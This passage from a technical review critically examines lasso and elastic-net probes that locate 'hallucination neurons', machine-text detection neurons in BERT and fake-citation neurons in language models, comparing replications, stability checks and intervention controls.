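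Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They used the same all-right or all-wrong filter, but fixed C at 1.0 and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. A separate probe for each dataset gave these results:

| Dataset | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUC |
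|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

So between two and nine neurons can predict wrong answers, sometimes very well. Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in the same Gemma model. The different choice of C could easily explain the difference in number.

Cavus and colleagues report that detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceeds the original results, but they compare different quantities. Their "gap" is the AUC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the accuracy minus that of random neurons. A closer comparison is between the accuracies of probes trained on TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B, in percent:

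| Test set | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| BioASQ | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| NQ-Open | 70.7 | 65.3 |

That is a reasonable replication, a little worse on two datasets and better on the third. However, Cavus and colleagues tested detection only against a majority-class baseline, so they didn't replicate the comparison with random neurons.

Gao and colleagues excluded questions the model declined to answer, whereas the automatic judge in the re-examination counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A question that the model declines ten times is therefore labeled a hallucination in the training data, so the probe may partly be detecting refusals.

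### How much the diagnostics prove

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour. The first three, on Gemma 3 4B, look bad for H-neurons:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Mean Jaccard similarity of resampled sets | Also among the top L2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (a separate run) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
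| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons have a strongly correlated partner outside the set, and a lasso can choose almost arbitrarily between such neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probe detects hallucination but doesn't locate it in unique neurons. They are probably right, though the individual checks vary in strength. They acknowledge that their cutoffs (a correlation of 0.7, a Jaccard similarity of 0.7 and an overlap of one half) are rules of thumb.

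The correlations are too high to be a fluke of searching through 348,160 columns. Even with only 200 examples, the largest chance correlation for one neuron would be around 0.35 if the values are roughly normal. But there is no figure for how many unselected neurons also have a partner this highly correlated. CETT may also create some of the correlation, because it divides every neuron's value in a layer by the same output length, so the values all rise together when that length falls.

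A neuron that correlates with a selected neuron isn't necessarily a substitute for it. If the selected neuron has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, a neuron correlated with it at 0.7 could have a label correlation anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. Replacing each selected neuron with its most correlated neighbor and retraining the probe would show whether the replacements predict the label as well as the originals.

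The stability check is strict for short lists. If two sets of four neurons share three, their Jaccard similarity is 0.6, so a single replacement fails the check. Two sets of eight fail after two replacements. Two random sets of this size would almost never share a neuron, so similarities of 0.45 to 0.69 mean that a good part of each set recurs across resamples. Lasso probes for AI-written text in BERT were somewhat more stable, with much longer lists. The averages are also rough because there were only five resamples.

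The comparison with L2 is the weakest of the three. A neuron counts as agreement only if it is among the top four to ten of 348,160 under both penalties, so one ranked 50th would count as a disagreement. The rankings can also differ even if the lasso's selection is not arbitrary, because an L2 penalty lowers the rank of neurons with many near-copies.

Another check is to compare the neurons selected for different datasets. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. One neuron in layer 16 appears in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Four shared neurons are far more than we would expect from random selection across the whole network. However, a lasso on unstandardized values tends to select the neurons that vary most, so some overlap is likely even if the datasets have no mechanism in common.

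### Did suppression do more than random damage?

The remaining check is an intervention, this time with a control. Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, or the same number of random neurons from the same layers, and measured how many questions the model answered correctly, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons doubled |
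|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 46.7 |

On TriviaQA, switching off the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. That one-point difference is five questions in 500. On BioASQ, switching off random neurons raises accuracy by 1.8 points, which is twice the size of the drop from switching off the selected ones.

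Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a significant effect beyond the random baseline. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one (p < 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma), not the selected neurons with the random ones. Random sets change accuracy so much that one would need many random draws to know whether the selected neurons are unusual.

If these neurons cause hallucinations, switching them off should make the model more accurate or more willing to admit ignorance, but accuracy fell. Because the judge counts refusals as wrong, the fall could hide an increase in refusals, which the over-compliance theory would predict. Counting refusals separately would show whether it does. Accuracy also fell slightly when the neurons were doubled, so a simpler explanation is that the model works best unmodified.

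### Other replications

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes on CETT values from five models with three to eight billion parameters. They covered six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The probes' average AUC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on, but fell to 0.563 on other domains, not much better than guessing.

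Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their domains also use different tasks. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence and the code questions ask whether a program is vulnerable, so a "hallucination" here is often just a wrong classification. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both involve structured reasoning. These are also the only two domains with multiple-choice questions about a passage or a fact, and the shared format seems at least as likely an explanation. In the other two studies, the TriviaQA probes transferred much better to biomedical questions, which those studies also posed as open questions.

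When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each probe with five random seeds, the sets of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, close to the lower values from Cavus and colleagues. They also tried the scaling intervention on three models. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less. Neither effect was significant. This weakens the case that the neurons drive factual errors, but it doesn't contradict the original compliance results, which concern a different behaviour.

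*Readable but Not Controllable*, a study of medical questions, found far less sparsity than the original work. Its L1 probes kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of a single layer. With about 21,000 examples, the penalty may well have been weak, so the counts may reflect the set-up as much as the models. Random sets of 500 neurons came within 0.007 of the best AUC in all four models.

That last result is weaker evidence that the signal is everywhere than it seems, because the study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B got 74% of the questions from one medical exam dataset wrong and only 5% of those from an artificial dataset. A probe can score well on such a mixture by recognizing which dataset a question comes from, and a few hundred random neurons would probably be enough for that. Meditron's AUC was 0.796 on the pooled questions but only about 0.6 within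 each of the two exam datasets. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is better, because its AUC was between 0.785 and 0.974 within every dataset.

### What an elastic-net refit would test

No one seems to have published an elastic-net refit of the original TriviaQA experiment. The closest work is *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. It applies an elastic net to CETT values from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 1,769,472 neurons, to predict errors in references that the model writes from memory. The researchers fitted the probe to 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that it selected with a positive weight in more than 60% of the fits. This left 224 neurons for errors in titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed the filter.

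The shuffled-label test is good evidence that the probes found a real signal, but the L2 term's contribution is unclear because the study has no lasso-only probe for comparison. The penalty may be much further from a lasso than its mixing ratio of 0.8 suggests. That ratio makes λ2 a quarter of λ1, but if the CETT values aren't standardized and have a standard deviation of about 0.01, it amounts to a λ2 of 25 times λ1 on the standardized scale.

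A refit of the TriviaQA probe should therefore standardize the features first, hold λ1 fixed and raise λ2 from zero. Under logistic loss, λ2 would have to reach roughly 0.075 before it noticeably evened out the weights of two neurons with a correlation of 0.7. If the neurons correlated with the selected ones then received similar weights, and accuracy on new questions stayed the same, the lasso had only picked representatives of larger groups. If their weights stayed at zero despite the high correlations, there would be better reason to think the original neurons were special.

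The refit would also allow a better intervention. Researchers could compare switching off a whole group of correlated neurons with switching off only the lasso's choice from that group, and with switching off an equally large set of random neurons with similar CETT values. If the signal is redundant and the model uses it, switching off the whole group should change the answers more than either alternative.

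## Do the selected neurons matter to the model, or only to the probe?

Selected neurons clearly matter to the probes, but whether they matter to the network is much less certain, because many studies test them on recorded activations without rerunning the network.

Researchers can remove neurons from the probe's input, usually by replacing each neuron's activations with their average. They can also swap values in the probe's input, for example by giving a human-written text the values that the neurons had on a machine-written one. Or they can change the neurons inside the running network and see how this affects what it writes or predicts. Only changing the running network tests whether the network uses the neurons, because the other two tests would give the same results even if no later layer used them.

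### A lasso probe for machine-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald ran both kinds of probe-input test on the BERT neurons that their lasso selected for recognizing machine-written text. The texts came from RAID, a benchmark of human and machine writing. The six generators were two base models trained only to predict text (GPT-2 and MPT-30B) and four models also trained to follow instructions (GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Cohere Command). For each generator, they used 3,750 machine-written and 3,750 human-written texts, including news articles, book passages and Reddit posts.

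BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, and the study's 9,216 neurons are the coordinates of that token's vector after each of the 12 layers. For each of the 15 lasso fits, the study trained a separate ridge probe on all 9,216 neurons and used it to evaluate the later tests. For each generator, 45 to 62 neurons appeared in at least 12 of the lasso fits, and the study calls these the stable set.

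To choose C, they repeated the selection over a grid of penalty strengths and sample sizes. With 7,500 texts, the results were:

| C | Similarity for the least stable generator | Average neurons selected, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 13–22 |
| 0.002 | 0.76 | 33–44 |
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 78–103 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 120–183 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 179–327 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 283–642 |

Stability alone would have favoured C = 0.001. But the researchers also required at least 50 neurons per fit, to have enough for their interventions, and that left 0.005 as the most stable option. The size of the selected sets therefore partly reflects this minimum. (The appendix says that both stronger penalties select fewer than 22 neurons, but its own grid shows 33 to 44 at C = 0.002.)

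In the grid, a perfect stability score can also mean that the probe selected nothing. This happens with 500 texts and C = 0.005, because the similarity between two empty sets counts as 1. At these settings λ1 is 0.4, so the probe could select a neuron only if its class means were more than 1.6 standard deviations apart.

Even a reproducible selection can miss neurons that the model relies on. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which audits methods of selecting neurons in language models, found that a ranking by mean activation hardly changed from one sample of texts to another. But removing the 30% of units ranked lowest made the model's predictions drastically worse.

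### Swapping values and averaging them out

For the swapping test, Blicharz and Grunwald paired each human-written text with a machine-written one of the same type, such as two news articles. They copied the machine text's values for the selected neurons into the human text's row and ran the ridge probe on it again. A flip means the probe's classification changed from human to machine. They also ran the swap in the other direction and repeated both swaps with random sets of neurons of the same size. Each fit used its own 53 to 92 selected neurons, not the stable set.

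For the removal test, they replaced the same neurons' values with their averages. In each pair below, the first figure is for the selected neurons and the second for random ones:

| Generator | Accuracy of the full probe (%) | Flips to machine (%) | Flips to human (%) | Accuracy lost by averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 1.23 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9 | 3.13 / 0.32 | 2.41 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.00 |
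| MPT | 97.2 | 1.52 / 0.14 | 1.36 / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Mistral | 97.1 | 1.73 / 0.12 | 1.35 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| LLaMA | 98.6 | 1.07 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| Cohere | 90.5 | 8.15 / 0.79 | 5.74 / 0.77 | 1.06 / 0.06 |

Swapping the values of the selected neurons flips predictions 7 to 16 times as often as swapping those of random neurons, but replacing the values with averages makes almost no difference except for Cohere. The swap still leaves 92% to 99% of predictions unchanged, so the paper's description of the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase" overstates how easy it is to inject.

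A new probe trained on the stable set alone scored between 86.5% (Cohere) and 97.2% (GPT-4), which is 1.6 to 4.6 points below the full probe. That is impressive for about 0.6% of the neurons, but the study doesn't include a probe trained on the same number of random neurons. In Fan and colleagues' work on parts of speech, a probe on 100 random BERT neurons scored within four points of one on the lasso's best 100. The stable set was also chosen partly using the test texts, since every text was in the training data for 12 of the 15 fits, but this probably raises the scores only slightly.

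### How redundancy produces both results

The ridge probe spreads its weight over thousands of overlapping neurons, so the selected ones supply only a small part of its score. Suppose a positive score means "machine" and a negative one means "human". On a typical human text, the selected neurons contribute −1 and all the others −5. On a machine text, the selected neurons contribute +1. Now compare this human text with a borderline one, where the other neurons contribute only −0.5:

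| Change to the probe's input | Typical human text | Borderline human text |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −1.5 |
| Selected neurons averaged out | −5 | −0.5 |
| Selected neurons swapped | −4 | +0.5 |
| All other neurons averaged out | −1 | −1 |

Averaging moves the score by 1 and flips neither text. Swapping moves it by 2, enough to flip the borderline text but not the typical one. In the last row, the selected neurons still classify both texts by themselves. The real probe likewise still scored roughly 82% to 97% when the researchers averaged out everything except the stable set.

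Flip rates therefore depend heavily on how many texts lie near the boundary. Cohere's texts flip most often, and the full probe also classifies them least accurately. The average change in the score would be a better measure for comparing generators.

A confident prediction can also flip. In one example, the probe gave a human-written news article a 0.7% probability of being machine-written. After the researchers swapped in 62 values from an article by Cohere, the probability rose to 65.4%. But the same round of swaps did not flip the prediction for 703 of 750 human texts.

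The stable sets for different generators have little in common, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.07. GPT-4's set shares no neurons with GPT-2's or MPT's. Even so, quite different sets evidently carry much of the same information. Neurons selected without any texts from one family of generators could still be used to detect that family with 76% to 94% accuracy, compared with 89% to nearly 100% for all neurons.

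### Why the flips say little about BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald ran BERT once, stored its activations, and did the rest of their analysis on the stored values. The ridge probe learned to recognize machine-written text. BERT itself was trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another, so it makes no prediction about whether a text is machine-written that changing its neurons could flip.

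Swapping neurons' values changes a linear probe's score by the sum of each swapped neuron's weight times the change in its value. The lasso and ridge probes learned the same labels from the same texts, so neurons useful to one unsurprisingly have more influence than average in the other. The paper presents the flips as causal evidence, but they are causal evidence only about what changes the ridge probe's answer.

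The swapped rows are also unlike anything BERT would produce. If the lasso selected coordinate 17 in layer 5, the swap changes that coordinate there but not in layers 4 or 6. In a running network, a change in layer 5 would also affect the later layers.

Some of the stable neurons are in the final layer, so no later layer uses them. This layer holds 30% to 36% of the stable neurons for the four instruction-trained generators, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT. The study tentatively links the difference to instruction training, though it has only two base models to compare. In BERT's original training, the first token's final vector was used only to judge whether one passage follows another, so changing it could not affect the words BERT predicts elsewhere in the text.

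A detector fine-tuned from BERT would allow a proper test, since its output is the label itself. Researchers could change the selected neurons in an earlier layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes more than when they change comparable random neurons.

### The lasso against one-at-a-time selection

The lasso's sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 to 0.19 with the sets that the study selected by each neuron's individual AUC. The paper calls them largely non-overlapping, but Jaccard similarity is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. For MPT, the lasso selected 61 neurons and 784 passed the AUC test, so the similarity would be only 0.08 even if all 61 were among the 784.

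The set sizes and similarities are enough to work out roughly how many neurons the two sets share:

| Generator | Lasso neurons | AUC neurons | Jaccard similarity | Share of lasso neurons also in the AUC set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 18% |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 71% |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 66% |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 71% |
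| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 24% |

For four generators, then, most of the neurons the lasso selects are individually informative, and the lasso has mainly picked a subset of a much larger group of such neurons. For GPT-2 and Cohere, most of the selected neurons fail the AUC test and are useful mainly in combination with others.

The paper prefers the lasso because it supposedly preserves accuracy with far fewer neurons. For MPT, it reports that accuracy falls by 0.05 points when the probe keeps only the lasso's set and by 6.90 when it keeps only the AUC set. However, the lasso figures are identical to those for averaging the selected neurons out, and keeping only the stable set lowers MPT's accuracy by about 7.5 points. The comparison therefore seems to show the effect of removing each set, so a small loss means that the probe barely needs those neurons. Removing 784 overlapping neurons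 reduces accuracy far more than removing 61 representatives, as we would expect if the neurons are redundant, but the comparison doesn't include removing a random set of 784.

### What the protocol takes from earlier work

Most of what Blicharz and Grunwald say about *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is inaccurate. They say they follow its protocol, which they describe as selecting neurons with a lasso and then refitting a ridge probe on them. They also credit the paper with introducing the method, applying it to GPT-2 and LLaMA, and showing that the selected sets are stable across seeds and subsets of the data.

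The 2023 paper studies seven Pythia models, not GPT-2 or LLaMA. It treats ranking neurons by lasso weights as one of several existing methods and credits it to Dalvi et al. (2019). It proposes an exact search for the best small set of neurons and a procedure that repeatedly discards the weakest neurons and retrains the probe. It refits a probe on the k chosen neurons but doesn't test whether different seeds lead to the same choice.

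The lasso had no great advantage in that paper's comparison either. With one neuron, its average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.818, compared with 0.832 for picking the neuron whose mean activation differed most between classes. With eight neurons, the lasso scored 0.906 and the difference-in-means method scored 0.890. Eight random neurons scored 0.755.

The two studies also mean different things by "neuron". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reserves the word for feed-forward units and argues that there is little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. The BERT study uses those coordinates as its neurons and acknowledges the difference in a footnote. Its swapping and averaging tests also differ from the earlier protocol because their ridge probe covers all 9,216 neurons instead of only the selected ones.

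### Changing neurons inside the model

Dalvi and colleagues had already tested the neurons LCA selected in 2019, by setting neurons in their translation model's encoder to zero and measuring the effect in BLEU, a score of how closely translations match human ones. For comparison, they developed a ranking that needs no labels. They trained three models on different thirds of the data and ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another model. The idea is that separately trained models will all develop the neurons the task requires.

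Removing the top 50 neurons in this cross-model ranking, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. In the English–French model, removing LCA's top neurons for part of speech or semantic tags hurt translation less than removing the top cross-model neurons, but more than removing the bottom ones. The network therefore depends to some extent on LCA's neurons, but less than on the top cross-model neurons.

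The experiment has no random set for comparison, so LCA's neurons may be no more important to translation than average. Overall translation quality is also a coarse measure. If certain neurons carry verb tense, removing them should produce wrong tenses, which might hardly affect BLEU. The paper mentions preliminary experiments in which changing verb-tense neurons controlled whether the translation was in the present or past tense.

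*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* measured such specific effects in Pythia models. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, holding a single "French" neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. Removing single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The paper suggests that the model had computed the facts earlier, or that other neurons compensated for the removed ones.

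The clearest recent test of a penalized selection against random neurons comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. The researchers switched off the neurons that their elastic net had linked to errors in each part of a reference, or multiplied their activations by four, while Qwen2.5-32B wrote new references. These are the percentages it got right:

| Part of the reference | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
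|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones for four of the five parts (p = 0.062). The gains over the unchanged model are less convincing. With only about 100 references per condition, titles and authors each improved by about six references, while years and venues got worse.

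The random results are also strange, because title accuracy fell by 16 points even though the largest selected set has only 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons. A single draw that hit an important neuron could explain this, and showing the five draws separately would help to settle it. Multiplying the selected neurons by four lowered every score, but this test had no random control. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles.

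Vaddi and Vaddi found that their selected hallucination neurons had effects close to those of random neurons. *Readable but Not Controllable* found the same, though it chose its neurons by contribution instead of with a penalty.

Random sets of equal size are a weak control, because a penalty can favour particular layers or neurons with large activations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a vision-language model, adds stricter controls. One has the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, but chosen at random. Another replaces each selected neuron with one from the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10% of its own, or the closest available if none is. The researchers draw each control 20 times. For the citation neurons, matching how much each neuron's contribution varies would also make sense, since the penalty may have favoured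 neurons whose contributions vary widely.
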